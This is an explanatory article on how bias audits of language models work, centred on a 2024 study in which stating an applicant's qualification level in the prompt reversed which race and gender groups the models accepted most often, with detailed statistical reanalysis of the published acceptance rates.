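# How Stated Qualifications in a Prompt Change the Measured Gender and Racial Bias of Language Models

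## How a bias audit of a language model works

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a prompt, which is the instructions and material a user gives it. Employers can use one to screen job applications, lenders to assess borrowers, and hospitals to assess patients. A bias audit tests whether the model's decisions depend on a person's race or gender. The usual method is the correspondence audit, in which the auditor submits applications that are identical except for a cue to race or gender, most often a name, and compares the decisions. The result can depend on how the prompt describes the applicant. An, Acquaye and colleagues found in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (2024) that a few words about how qualified the applicant was changed which group had the highest acceptance rate.

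### From fictitious résumés to prompts

The method is much older than language models. Researchers in the United Kingdom were sending matched applications to employers by about 1970. The best-known American version is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), by the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan. They answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 fictitious résumés, and randomly assigned each résumé a name like Emily Walsh or one like Lakisha Washington. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with African-American-sounding names.

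Ordinary labour statistics could not show whether employers discriminate by race. Employers see things about applicants that surveys leave out, so a difference in hiring between two groups with the same recorded schooling may come from something the researcher never observes. Earlier studies had sent pairs of trained actors to apply in person, but two actors never match exactly, and they know what the study is for. When researchers instead send paper résumés with randomly assigned names, the same résumé sometimes carries one kind of name and sometimes the other, so the applicant's other characteristics can correlate with race only by chance.

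In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters repeated the exercise on a far larger scale, sending 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs to 108 large firms. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with distinctively White names and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names, a difference of 2.1 percentage points.

An auditor of a language model keeps this design but replaces the employer with the model. The test is cleaner in one respect, because the auditor can submit exactly the same application under every name. A model given each prompt in a fresh session has no record of earlier prompts. A recruiter would notice the same résumé under two names, so field experimenters send different résumés to the same vacancy, and Kline and colleagues also waited a day or two between pairs.

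An audit can also use real applications. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues had a model rate 801 people who had applied for teaching posts in a Texas school district. Comparing the ratings of the actual men and women, or of the actual Black and White applicants, could not show whether a difference came from bias in the model or a real difference in qualifications. So they made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four races and two genders, by changing names, pronouns and other details that indicated race or gender. Any difference in average rating between the versions then had to come from these changes.

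### The parts of a test prompt

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) closely adapts the experiment by Kline and colleagues to 14 models. Its prompt has five parts.

| Part | Example | What the auditor does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Act as an HR hiring manager and decide whether this candidate gets a phone screen | Keeps it fixed throughout |
| Job | Firm, title, location and date of a real job posting | Keeps it fixed within a pair, varies it between pairs |
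| Description of the applicant | Education, employment history, age | Keeps it fixed within a pair, varies it between pairs |
| Identity cue | First and last name | Changes it within the pair |
| Answer format | Exactly one word, "yes" or "no" | Keeps it fixed throughout |

A prompt template is a fixed text with blanks for the items that change. Software fills in the blanks many thousands of times. In the test for racial bias, for example, each of the 14 models judged 24,024 pairs.

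Studies differ widely in how they handle these parts. The answer may be a yes or no, a score from 1 to 5, or a ranking of four applicants. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) used all three with the same applications. The description of the applicant may be a whole résumé or just a stated qualification level, which is a summary phrase such as "somewhat qualified". A prompt with no description is an unspecified prompt.

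Whatever the format, both groups must get the same applications. When Vohra and Ravikiran tested two rewordings of their instructions, a flaw in their schedule paired Black names with weaker applications. The applications given Black names in this test had averaged 2.96 out of 5 in the main test, compared with 3.39 for those given White names. One rewording then seemed to disadvantage Black applicants by 0.32 points, but the effect fell to 0.01 points once the analysis compared the groups on shared applications.

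### Names as identity cues

Names are convenient because nearly every application has one and the auditor can change it without changing anything else, but they must be chosen with care. Bertrand and Mullainathan used Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 to find names far more frequent in one racial group than in the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they would attribute to each name, with 30 people per name. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively African-American in the birth records but which many people did not perceive that way. Gaebler and colleagues did a similar check with language models, asking them to state each fictitious applicant's race and gender. In most cases, the answers matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time.

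*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) points out that names signal social status and familiarity as well as race, and that no audit based on names can fully separate the three. Such an audit therefore measures the response to all three together. Bertrand and Mullainathan looked for an effect of class in their own data, using the education of mothers who gave their children each name, and found little relationship with callbacks. That is reassuring about the employers they studied in 2001 and 2002, but it does not necessarily apply to a language model, which may have learned quite different associations from its training text.

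There is also no standard list of names. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) draws on three published sources of names typical of Black and White Americans, and no name appears in all three. Auditors can instead use a pronoun, a dialect, or an explicit label such as "a Black woman" as the cue. Auditors who want to isolate one cue have to remove the others, so An and colleagues took "his" and "her" out of their templates.

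### From decisions to a gap

Suppose an auditor submits each of ten applications for a clerk's job twice, once under a White-sounding name and once under a Black-sounding name. The following results are invented.

| Model's decisions on the application | Number of applications |
|---|---|
| Accepted under both names | 3 |
| Accepted under the White-sounding name only | 3 |
| Accepted under the Black-sounding name only | 1 |
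| Rejected under both names | 3 |

The model accepted six of the ten applications under White-sounding names and four of the ten under Black-sounding names, so the acceptance rates are 60% and 40%. The gap is the White rate minus the Black rate, or 60 − 40 = +20 percentage points. A percentage point is a unit of difference between two percentages. The relative difference is 50%, because six acceptances are 50% more than four. Gao and colleagues subtract in the same order, so a positive gap favours White applicants and a negative gap favours Black applicants.

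Percentage points have a drawback near the ends of the scale. If a model accepts 99% of one group, no other group can be more than one point ahead. Analysts therefore often turn an acceptance rate *p* into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the acceptance rate divided by the rejection rate:

log-odds = ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) )

A rate of 50% has log-odds of zero, and the scale has no limit in either direction. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) reports its results in log-odds, where a rise of 1.0 takes an acceptance rate from 50% to 73%. The choice of scale can change which of two gaps looks larger. A fall from 50% to 45% and a fall from 99% to 94% are both five percentage points, but the first is 0.20 in log-odds and the second is 1.84, because the second multiplies the number of rejections by six. In the middle of the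 range, the two scales give similar comparisons. Among the employers Kline and colleagues studied, the penalty for a Black name was 2.1 percentage points, or 0.115 in log-odds.

### Telling a gap from chance

Sampling error is the part of a measured gap that comes from which applications and names happened to be in the test. Another ten applications might have produced no gap. Language models add more variation because the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. Morla and colleagues repeat each decision to measure this variation.

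A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. The analyst shuffles the group labels, recalculates the gap, and repeats this many times (An and colleagues did it 5,000 times). The *p*-value is the share of shuffles that match or exceed the real gap. In the invented example, shuffling labels within pairs changes the gap only for the four applications that got two different decisions. Those four allow 16 arrangements of the labels, and 10 of them give a gap of at least 20 points in either direction. The *p*-value is therefore 0.63, so the 20-point gap is no evidence of bias, although the same proportions in a thousand applications would be overwhelming evidence.

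Auditors correct for multiple comparisons to limit false positives. By convention, a result is statistically significant when its *p*-value is below 0.05, so an auditor who makes 36 comparisons on an unbiased model should expect about two "significant" gaps by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models, so they lowered the threshold to 0.0036, and two racial gaps that had been significant at 0.05 no longer were. Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons across hiring, lending and medical triage, and none was significant after a somewhat less strict correction.

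An interaction is the amount by which a gap changes when something else in the application or the prompt changes. Kline and colleagues found an interaction between gender and race. A female name raised the contact rate by about 0.7 percentage points for White applicants and lowered it by about 0.7 points for Black applicants, so the gender gap differed by about 1.4 points between the two groups. Averaged over all applicants, a female name had almost no effect.

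### Why the sign matters

The size of a gap shows how unequal the treatment is, and its sign shows which group is treated worse. Some summary measures, such as the distance between the best-treated and worst-treated groups, drop the sign. They can show that there is a problem but not how to fix it. A vendor whose screening tool rejects too many Black applicants might adjust the scores in their favour or add a prompt instruction to that effect. The same change to a tool that already favours Black applicants would make it treat everyone else even worse. Gao and colleagues regard a gap in either direction as a failure of equal treatment.

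Signed gaps in opposite directions cancel when they are averaged. In the experiment by Kline and colleagues, the average gender gap was near zero, although some firms favoured men and others favoured women, with a standard deviation between firms of 2.7 percentage points. A regulator who saw only the average would have concluded that there was nothing to correct.

A reversal occurs when the gap between two groups changes sign from one test condition to another, so that the group that was behind comes out ahead. Two small gaps can fall on opposite sides of zero because of sampling error, so establishing a reversal requires the interaction, or the difference between the gaps, to be larger than chance would explain. Ideally, each gap is also distinguishable from zero by itself.

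Audits of language models have found bias in opposite directions. Gaebler and colleagues found that models generally gave moderately higher ratings to women than to men, and to Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants than to White ones. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews an earlier audit with 42 prompt templates, in which names associated with Black women received the least advantageous advice. Vohra and Ravikiran observe that such studies differ in their models, application materials, identity cues and measures all at once, so comparing them cannot show which difference explains the conflicting results.

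The way a prompt describes an applicant may affect the measured bias, and there were reasons to suspect this before anyone audited a language model. Bertrand and Mullainathan found a wider racial gap among better résumés than among weaker ones. Kline and colleagues warn that an audit may miss bias against applicants whose qualifications fall outside the range it covered. Yet a typical audit of a language model describes applicants in only one way and reports the gap it measures as a property of the model. The gap might differ in size, or even in sign, for applicants whom the prompt describes differently.

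## The experiment in which stated qualifications changed who was favoured

An and colleagues asked language models to write an email telling a job applicant the outcome of an application. They used the same applicant names in four versions of the prompt. Three versions opened with a sentence describing the applicant as "highly qualified", "somewhat qualified" or "not qualified", and the fourth gave no description. No version specified whether to accept or reject the applicant, so the model had to choose.

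An and colleagues published the study in August 2024 and tested models from 2023: Mistral-7b, three sizes of Meta's Llama2 (7b, 13b and 70b) and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The number before the "b" is a model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training. Later models behave differently. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured White and male names, but none of the models they tested from 2024 or later significantly favoured either. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) found an average advantage for female and Black candidates across 29 models.

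A model can change while its name stays the same. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) repeated an audit after a year using the same model identifier and found a significantly different pattern of bias. This problem affects GPT-3.5 because OpenAI runs it on its own servers. An and colleagues ran Mistral and Llama2 on their own machines, so other researchers with the same model files can repeat those tests.

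### Names and templates

The first names came from two American datasets, one with data on race and the other on gender. An and colleagues kept names with more than 1,000 occurrences and assigned each to the race and gender of most of its bearers. They then selected 300 names, taking the 50 in each of the six groups that had the largest share of bearers from that group's race.

| Group | Examples of the 50 names |
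|---|---|
| White women | Molly, Susan, Kathleen |
| White men | Connor, Wyatt, Scott |
| Black women | Latoya, Ebony, Shanice |
| Black men | Darius, Jermaine, Malik |
| Hispanic women | Marisol, Luz, Yesenia |
| Hispanic men | Diego, Javier, Luis |

Fewer than 15 Asian names qualified, so the study has no Asian group. Below, phrases such as "White men" refer to applicants with names typical of that group.

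These groups of names also differ in how many tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model splits them into. White male names are more likely than others to be a single token because they are common in the training text. *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) tested 686 names in a task about social situations and found that the number of tokens in a name affected a model's answers even among names of the same race and gender. A gap between two groups in the hiring test may therefore partly reflect how common their names are.

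The prompts combined the four qualification conditions with five wordings of the request and 41 role options, giving 820 templates. The role options were 40 occupations, such as carpenter and software engineer, and one with no role specified. An and colleagues wrote the first wording and had ChatGPT paraphrase it four times, because language models can react to small changes in phrasing.

They ran the full set three times on Mistral-7b, Llama2-7b and Llama2-13b, producing 756,000 emails per model. (That total fits 42 roles better than 41, but the discrepancy is too small to affect the results much.) To save money, they used only seven roles for Llama2-70b and GPT-3.5, producing 48,000 and 19,200 emails respectively. They published acceptance rates by qualification level only for the first three models, so the finding about stated qualifications comes only from those three.

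An and colleagues acknowledge that employers are unlikely to use a model in exactly this way. They left out résumés because each one adds many details that could affect the decision. Testing every combination of those details would have been infeasible, and the results might have held only for the résumés they chose. They regard the stated qualification level as a summary judgment of the rest of an application, and the experiment as an early warning of problems that might arise elsewhere in hiring.

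### Turning emails into acceptance rates

An and colleagues had more than two million emails, too many to read, so they trained a program to sort them into acceptances and rejections. They labelled 1,200 emails by hand and used 840 of them to train a support vector machine, a standard method for sorting items into two classes. It used the words in each email, giving more weight to words that were rare across the whole collection. They first removed the applicants' names so that the program could not treat groups differently by name. The program correctly sorted 97% of the 180 emails kept back for testing.

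They then read another 180 emails from each model, 30 per group, to check that each was a proper email with a clear outcome. The share that passed ranged from 83% for Mistral to 100% for GPT-3.5. On those emails, the program scored between 0.94 and 1.00 on F1, an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect.

Errors of a few per cent are larger than many of the gaps in the study, but if they are equally common in every group, they make gaps look slightly smaller and do not create them. Errors matter more when almost every email is a rejection, because a few misread rejections could then make up much of the apparent acceptance rate. Error rates may also differ between groups. In Mistral, 93% of the emails to White men passed the check, but only 77% of those to White women did. With 30 emails per group, this difference could easily be chance, and An and colleagues found no significant differences between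 groups. But a check this small could also miss a real difference of ten points.

An and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether each group's acceptance rate differed significantly from the average for all six groups at the same qualification level. They did not compare the groups with each other.

### Acceptance rates at each qualification level

The table gives their acceptance rates in per cent. A dagger (†) marks a rate that differed from the average with a *p*-value below 0.05, and a double dagger (‡) marks one with a *p*-value below 0.01.

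| Model and group | Unspecified | Highly qualified | Somewhat qualified | Not qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b: White women | 77.30 | 98.47 | 42.90‡ | 0.24 |
| Mistral-7b: White men | 76.54 | 98.46 | 52.83‡ | 0.27 |
| Mistral-7b: Black women | 77.63† | 99.00‡ | 51.24 | 0.23 |
| Mistral-7b: Black men | 75.57† | 98.56 | 48.60 | 0.31 |
| Mistral-7b: Hispanic women | 76.95 | 98.95‡ | 51.13 | 0.30 |
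| Mistral-7b: Hispanic men | 75.49† | 98.22‡ | 45.11† | 0.27 |
| Mistral-7b: average | 76.58 | 98.61 | 48.64 | 0.27 |
| Llama2-7b: White women | 52.14† | 77.49 | 58.36 | 10.11 |
| Llama2-7b: White men | 49.57‡ | 78.15 | 59.25‡ | 10.62† |
| Llama2-7b: Black women | 54.64‡ | 78.99† | 58.60 | 10.30 |
| Llama2-7b: Black men | 50.02† | 78.74 | 58.64 | 10.05 |
| Llama2-7b: Hispanic women | 52.44‡ | 77.42 | 56.36‡ | 9.81 |
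| Llama2-7b: Hispanic men | 47.47‡ | 76.53‡ | 55.66‡ | 9.63 |
| Llama2-7b: average | 51.05 | 77.89 | 57.81 | 10.09 |
| Llama2-13b: White women | 33.02 | 62.72‡ | 37.21‡ | 3.17† |
| Llama2-13b: White men | 30.62‡ | 61.83 | 37.10‡ | 3.19‡ |
| Llama2-13b: Black women | 34.81‡ | 61.02 | 33.10 | 2.95 |
| Llama2-13b: Black men | 31.91 | 61.05 | 34.07 | 2.70 |
| Llama2-13b: Hispanic women | 33.24† | 60.44 | 32.74† | 2.51‡ |
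| Llama2-13b: Hispanic men | 29.22‡ | 58.40‡ | 31.28‡ | 2.61† |
| Llama2-13b: average | 32.14 | 60.91 | 34.25 | 2.86 |

The stated level of qualification affects acceptance far more than the name does. Mistral accepted nearly everyone described as highly qualified and almost nobody described as not qualified. But the same phrase could have opposite effects on different models. Adding "somewhat qualified" to a prompt that didn't mention qualifications lowered Mistral's average acceptance rate by 28 points and raised Llama2-7b's by 7 points.

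When the prompt left qualifications unspecified, Black women had the highest acceptance rate in all three models. White men were below average in both Llama2 models and almost exactly average in Mistral. Among applicants described as somewhat qualified, White men were above average in all three models, by 4.2 points in Mistral, 1.4 in Llama2-7b and 2.9 in Llama2-13b. They had the highest rate in Mistral and Llama2-7b, and were a tenth of a point behind White women in Llama2-13b.

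### White men and Black women change places

The change is clearest in the gap between White men and Black women. The figures below are White men's acceptance rate minus Black women's, in percentage points, calculated from the published rates. The last column uses the rates that An and colleagues published for all four conditions together.

| Model | Unspecified | Highly qualified | Somewhat qualified | Not qualified | All four together |
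|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b | −1.09 | −0.54 | +1.59 | +0.04 | 0.00 |
| Llama2-7b | −5.07 | −0.84 | +0.65 | +0.32 | −1.19 |
| Llama2-13b | −4.19 | +0.81 | +4.00 | +0.24 | +0.09 |

In every model, Black women had a higher acceptance rate than White men when the prompt didn't state qualifications, and a lower one when it said "somewhat qualified". In Llama2-13b, the phrase raised White men's acceptance rate by 6.5 points and lowered Black women's by 1.7, which shifted the gap between them by 8.2 points in White men's favour. The shift was 5.7 points in Llama2-7b and 2.7 in Mistral.

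In Mistral, the gap between White men and Black women at "highly qualified" is half as large as in the unspecified prompts when measured in percentage points, but larger when measured in log-odds (−0.44 against −0.06). Mistral rejected 1.54% of highly qualified White men and 1.00% of highly qualified Black women, so White men were about one and a half times as likely to be rejected. The choice of scale matters much less for the reversal in the two Llama2 models, because their acceptance rates in the two relevant conditions all lie between 30% and 60%.

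The pooled rates show almost none of these differences. Mistral's pooled acceptance rate is 57.16% for both White men and Black women. In Llama2-13b, gaps of about four points in opposite directions leave a pooled gap of only 0.09 points. The pooled figure also depends on the mix of prompts. An and colleagues gave each condition a quarter of the emails, and an audit with more applicants described as somewhat qualified would have shown White men further ahead.

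Pooling also led to some overstatement in the paper. According to the abstract, White men have the highest acceptance rate in aggregate. In the pooled results, they have the highest rate in only one model, Mistral, where they tie with Black women. On the seven roles that all five models share, they do not have the highest rate in any model.

The evidence of a disadvantage for Hispanic men is more consistent. An and colleagues also grouped the occupations by the education they require, from no formal education to a doctorate. Hispanic men had the lowest acceptance rate in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and education level. The phrase "uniformly lowest" in one of the paper's headings is still too strong, because White women had a slightly lower pooled rate in Mistral and Hispanic women had a lower one in Llama2-70b.

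The paper also reports the range of the six pooled rates (the highest minus the lowest), which runs from 1.60 points in Llama2-70b to 3.78 in GPT-3.5. Morla and colleagues proved that chance alone makes the range over six groups about 2.25 times as large as the difference between two. Llama2-70b wrote 8,000 emails per group, and at that sample size random variation would produce a range of more than a point even if the model treated all names alike. An and colleagues suggest that larger models might be fairer, since Llama2-70b had the smallest range. Its small range fits that idea, but GPT-3.5's larger range is less certain because it comes from only 3,200 emails per group.

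### Women and men

An and colleagues report that women generally have higher acceptance rates than men when the prompt gives no level of qualification. They also report that when the prompt describes the applicant as somewhat qualified or not qualified, White applicants, and White men in particular, appear most likely to be accepted. The published rates support the first finding well. The next table, also calculated from those rates, gives women's acceptance rate minus men's within each race.

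| Model and race | Unspecified | Highly qualified | Somewhat qualified | Not qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b: White | +0.76 | +0.01 | −9.93 | −0.03 |
| Mistral-7b: Black | +2.06 | +0.44 | +2.64 | −0.08 |
| Mistral-7b: Hispanic | +1.46 | +0.73 | +6.02 | +0.03 |
| Llama2-7b: White | +2.57 | −0.66 | −0.89 | −0.51 |
| Llama2-7b: Black | +4.62 | +0.25 | −0.04 | +0.25 |
| Llama2-7b: Hispanic | +4.97 | +0.89 | +0.70 | +0.18 |
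| Llama2-13b: White | +2.40 | +0.89 | +0.11 | −0.02 |
| Llama2-13b: Black | +2.90 | −0.03 | −0.97 | +0.25 |
| Llama2-13b: Hispanic | +4.02 | +2.04 | +1.46 | −0.10 |

Women lead in all nine comparisons in the unspecified prompts, by 2.9 points on average. Stating any level of qualification mostly shrinks this lead towards zero rather than giving men a lead. Of the 27 gaps at a stated level, 24 are closer to zero than the gap for the same model and race in the unspecified prompts. Some of this shrinkage is again due to the floor and ceiling of the scale, especially in Mistral, but the lead also shrinks at "somewhat qualified" in both Llama2 models, where there is plenty of room for a gap.

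The three exceptions are all in Mistral at "somewhat qualified", and they differ in direction. White men are 9.9 points ahead of White women, the largest gap in the table, while Black women and Hispanic women are further ahead of the men of their own race than before. The male advantage among partly qualified applicants is therefore limited to White names in one model.

The statement about White applicants is also poorly supported in Mistral and Llama2-7b. At "somewhat qualified", Mistral accepted White men most often and White women least often. Averaged over women and men, its acceptance rate for White applicants was 47.9%, below the rates for Hispanic (48.1%) and Black (49.9%) applicants. In Llama2-7b, White applicants led Black applicants by only 0.2 points on the same average. The statement fits Llama2-13b, where White applicants of both genders were about three to six points ahead of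 everyone else.

When applicants are described as "not qualified", Mistral accepts Black men most often, at 0.31%, followed by Hispanic women at 0.30%. Each group receives between 70 and 100 acceptances out of more than 30,000 emails, and no group's rate differs significantly from the average. In both Llama2 models, however, White men have the highest rate, less than half a percentage point above that of Black women.

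### How strong the evidence is

Each acceptance rate in the main table is based on about 31,500 emails. If every email were an independent trial, the difference between two groups would have a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of about 0.4 percentage points for rates near 50%. Most of the gaps between White men and Black women in the two conditions that matter would then be many times larger than chance would explain.

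But the emails are not independent, because each group has only 50 names and each name is used in about 630 emails at each level. If a model accepts applicants called Connor unusually often for a reason unrelated to race or gender, that effect would average out only with more names, not with more emails about Connor.

The significance results suggest that this matters a lot. At "somewhat qualified", Black women's acceptance rate in Mistral was 2.6 points above the average, which would be about ten standard errors if the emails were independent. Yet An and colleagues did not find the difference significant. A permutation test that shuffled individual emails would probably have found it significant, but one that shuffled the 300 names might not have. They do not specify which they used.

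If the names were shuffled, the chance error can be roughly estimated from which results were significant and which were not. The standard error of a difference between two groups at "somewhat qualified" would be 2 to 3 points in Mistral, a little under 1 point in Llama2-7b, and 0.9 to 1.4 points in Llama2-13b. In the unspecified prompts, it would be 0.6 to 1 point in all three models.

By that standard, the three models give quite different degrees of support:

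- In Llama2-13b, the 4.2-point lead for Black women and the 4.0-point lead for White men are both well beyond chance, so this is a genuine reversal.
- In Llama2-7b, Black women's 5.1-point lead clearly disappears, but White men's 0.65-point lead is too small to distinguish from zero.
- In Mistral, neither gap between these two groups is clearly different from zero. The 9.9-point gap between White men and White women is much harder to attribute to chance.

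The comparison with the average supports the finding a little better. In both Llama2 models, the rate for white men is significantly below the average in the unspecified prompts and significantly above it at "somewhat qualified", with *p*-values below 0.01 each time. The large number of tests is not a serious worry here either, because 35 of the 72 rates in the main table differ significantly from the average, and chance alone would produce about four.

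An and colleagues did not test the interaction between group and stated qualifications, and a reader cannot test it by looking at which rates are significant. *The difference* (2005), by the statistician Andrew Gelman, warns against the common mistake of treating one significant and one non-significant result as proof that the two effects differ. In Llama2-7b, the rate for Black women is significantly above the average in the unspecified prompts but not at "somewhat qualified". This does not by itself establish a change. A proper test would calculate how much each name's acceptance rate changes between the two conditions and compare those changes between groups. Since every name appears in both conditions, a constant advantage for Connor would cancel out.

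The published rates also combine the five wordings within each level, so one wording could produce most of a reversal while the other four showed nothing. Checking this would require the acceptance rate for each name and wording, but the tables give only group totals. An and colleagues tried only one sentence for each level of qualification, so the result for "somewhat qualified" may not carry over to "partly qualified" or "meets most of the requirements".

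### The "confidence gap" suggestion

An and colleagues speculate that the models' behaviour could be related to a real or perceived "confidence gap" between women and men. They suggest that partly qualified women are less likely than partly qualified men to apply for a job because the women have less confidence in their qualifications.

The evidence about people is mixed. One of the two works they cite, *Confidence gap predicts gender pay gap among STEM graduates* (Sterling and colleagues, 2020), surveyed 559 engineering and computer science graduates and concerns confidence and pay at the start of a career rather than who applies for jobs. *Gender differences in response to requirements in job adverts* (Nicks, Gesiarz and colleagues, 2022) tested the claim about applications directly in an online experiment with 10,468 people. Men were willing to apply when they met 52.1% of the requirements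 and women when they met 55.7%. The difference appeared only among less qualified participants, as it would have to if the speculation were correct, but it was small.

Reluctance to apply also does not clearly explain why women who have applied would be accepted less often. If less qualified women tend not to apply, those who do should be better qualified on average, and Nicks and colleagues consider this a plausible reason why employers often hire women at a higher rate than men. If the speculation were right, men should also lead among somewhat qualified applicants of every race, but Hispanic women were ahead of Hispanic men in all three models.

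## Why the same model can favour different groups at different qualification levels

Adding the phrase "somewhat qualified" to the prompt switched Llama2-13b from accepting Black women more often than White men to accepting them less often, by about the same margin. Yet the average acceptance rate barely changed, rising from 32% to 34%. The only explanation An and colleagues offer is their speculation about confidence.

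This pattern has several possible explanations, and more than one may apply at once. Acceptance rates cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%, which limits the gap between groups near either end. The model may use a name to fill in missing information, or it may give the same qualification more weight under one name than under another. Training against bias may have worked only in some kinds of prompt. The particular phrase used to state the qualification may also be the cause. Some of these explanations can account for a smaller gap but not a reversed one.

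Log-odds make the pattern easier to compare across conditions. The table gives White men's log-odds of acceptance minus Black women's, calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Unspecified | Highly qualified | Somewhat qualified | Not qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b | −0.06 | −0.44 | +0.06 | +0.16 |
| Llama2-7b | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Llama2-13b | −0.19 | +0.03 | +0.18 | +0.08 |

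The two Llama2 models are the better test, because Mistral's figures for "highly qualified" and "not qualified" depend on very few rejections or acceptances.

### Ceilings and floors

Suppose a name adds 0.2 to the log-odds of acceptance, whatever else the prompt contains. An applicant with a 50% chance would rise to 55%. An applicant with a 98.6% chance, Mistral's average for the highly qualified, would gain only about 0.3 percentage points, because that chance is already close to 100%.

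Hispanic men in Llama2-13b come close to this pattern. They were 2.9 points below the average when the prompt didn't specify qualifications and only 0.25 points below it when the prompt described applicants as "not qualified", so their disadvantage seems to vanish. In log-odds, the disadvantage was 0.14 with no description, 0.10 at "highly qualified", 0.13 at "somewhat qualified" and 0.09 at "not qualified". Most of the apparent improvement occurs because rates for "not qualified" applicants are close to zero, which leaves little room for a gap in points.

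Ratings also have a ceiling, which can hide differences between groups. In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had 18 models rate applicants from 0 to 100. The hiring prompt described a strong candidate with eight years of relevant experience and every essential skill. The average rating was 94.7, and 14% of ratings were exactly 100. White men without degrees averaged 92.7, so no group could have averaged more than 7.3 points higher. Black women with degrees averaged 3.7 points higher. In a loan test where the average was 77.3 and no rating reached 100, the same gap was 2.9 points. The hiring gap was larger even though ratings had less room to rise, and the ceiling may have hidden part of it.

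A ceiling on acceptance rates cannot reverse a gap, because a higher log-odds always means a higher acceptance rate. This holds for averages over many jobs, since a name that raises the log-odds in every job raises the average acceptance rate. A ceiling also cannot explain much of the change in Llama2-13b's gap. The average acceptance rate was nearly the same in both conditions, so a constant effect of the name would have produced nearly the same gap in both.

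### Guesses about missing qualifications

Statistical discrimination occurs when a decision-maker who knows little about an applicant uses the applicant's group to estimate the missing information. Economists distinguish it from taste-based discrimination, which is a preference for one group regardless of what is known about the applicant. In *JobFair*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) trace the taste-based theory to Gary Becker in 1957 and the statistical theory to Kenneth Arrow and Edmund Phelps in the early 1970s.

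A simple version of the statistical theory treats the estimate of an applicant's quality as a weighted average:

estimate = *λ* × (evidence about the applicant) + (1 − *λ*) × (believed average of the group)

The weight *λ* runs from 0, when there is no evidence, to 1, when the evidence fully determines the estimate. Suppose two applicants both have evidence worth 70 points, but their groups have believed averages of 60 and 50. Their estimates are 60 and 50 with *λ* = 0, 68 and 66 with *λ* = 0.8, and both 70 with *λ* = 1. More evidence shrinks the gap towards zero but never reverses it.

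For a language model, the "believed average" would be the association between names and competence it learned in training. The theory then predicts a large gap when the prompt states no qualifications, and a small gap in the same direction at every stated level. Llama2-7b fits this prediction quite well. Black women's lead of 0.20 in log-odds falls to 0.05 or less at every stated level, and White men's small leads at the two lower levels could be due to chance. In Llama2-13b, the theory explains why Black women lose their lead but not why White men gain one.

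A constant preference for White men could explain a reversal if the model also assumes that Black women are better qualified when the prompt doesn't state qualifications. Stating them would remove the effect of that assumption and leave the preference, so White men should lead by a similar amount at every stated level. In Llama2-13b, they lead by 0.03, 0.18 and 0.08, but with 50 names per group, chance could account for much of the variation.

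The arithmetic of statistical discrimination fits Llama2-7b better than the usual account of where the model's guesses come from, because stereotypes don't easily explain the direction of those guesses. American employers in the correspondence experiments favoured White names, and stereotypes about competence mostly favour White people too. A model that had absorbed those stereotypes should accept Black women less often when it has no other information, yet they had the highest acceptance rate of any group when the prompt left qualifications unspecified.

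Two later studies tested directly for statistical discrimination. In one, Wang, Wu and colleagues had ten models score 300 real résumés with a line giving the applicant's gender, and varied how much of each résumé the models received. Seven models were significantly biased against men in at least one industry. In all but Llama3-8b and Claude 3 Sonnet, the bias did not change detectably with the amount of information, which counts against the idea that it came mainly from guessing qualifications from gender. But even a shortened résumé contains far more information than An and colleagues' unspecified prompts did, so most of the guessing might already have stopped. The test also treats any bias that varies with information as statistical, although ceilings or unequal responses to qualifications could produce the same variation.

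Wang, Shen and Thaler had models choose between two résumés that stated the candidate's gender, race and disability status. Some résumés had no work-experience section, which also removed the descriptions of the candidate's general skills. Being female added 0.136 to the log-odds of selection when the section was present and 0.096 when it was absent. Women's advantage was therefore smaller when information was missing, whereas the women in An and colleagues' study did best when the prompt contained no information at all. But the résumés lacked the section because the candidates had never worked, which counts against a candidate in a way that an unspecified prompt does not, and models were far less likely to choose them.

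### Unequal response to the same qualifications

In 1993, the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued that a correspondence audit could find discrimination where there was none, or miss it where it existed, even if the two groups were equal on average in every respect. Neumark (2012) explains the argument and proposes a remedy in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*.

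An employer sees only some of what makes an applicant productive. Call the visible part *q* and suppose that the employer invites anyone whose total productivity seems to exceed a threshold *c*. The invisible part averages zero in both groups but varies more in one than in the other. If it follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation *σ*, the probability of an invitation is

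*P* = Φ( (*q* − *c*) / *σ* )

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. Set *c* = 0, and let *σ* be 1 for Black applicants and 1.5 for White applicants.

| Quality of the test résumés | Black applicants (*σ* = 1) | White applicants (*σ* = 1.5) | White minus Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (*q* = −1) | 15.9% | 25.2% | +9.3 points |
| At the threshold (*q* = 0) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
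| Strong (*q* = +1) | 84.1% | 74.8% | −9.3 points |

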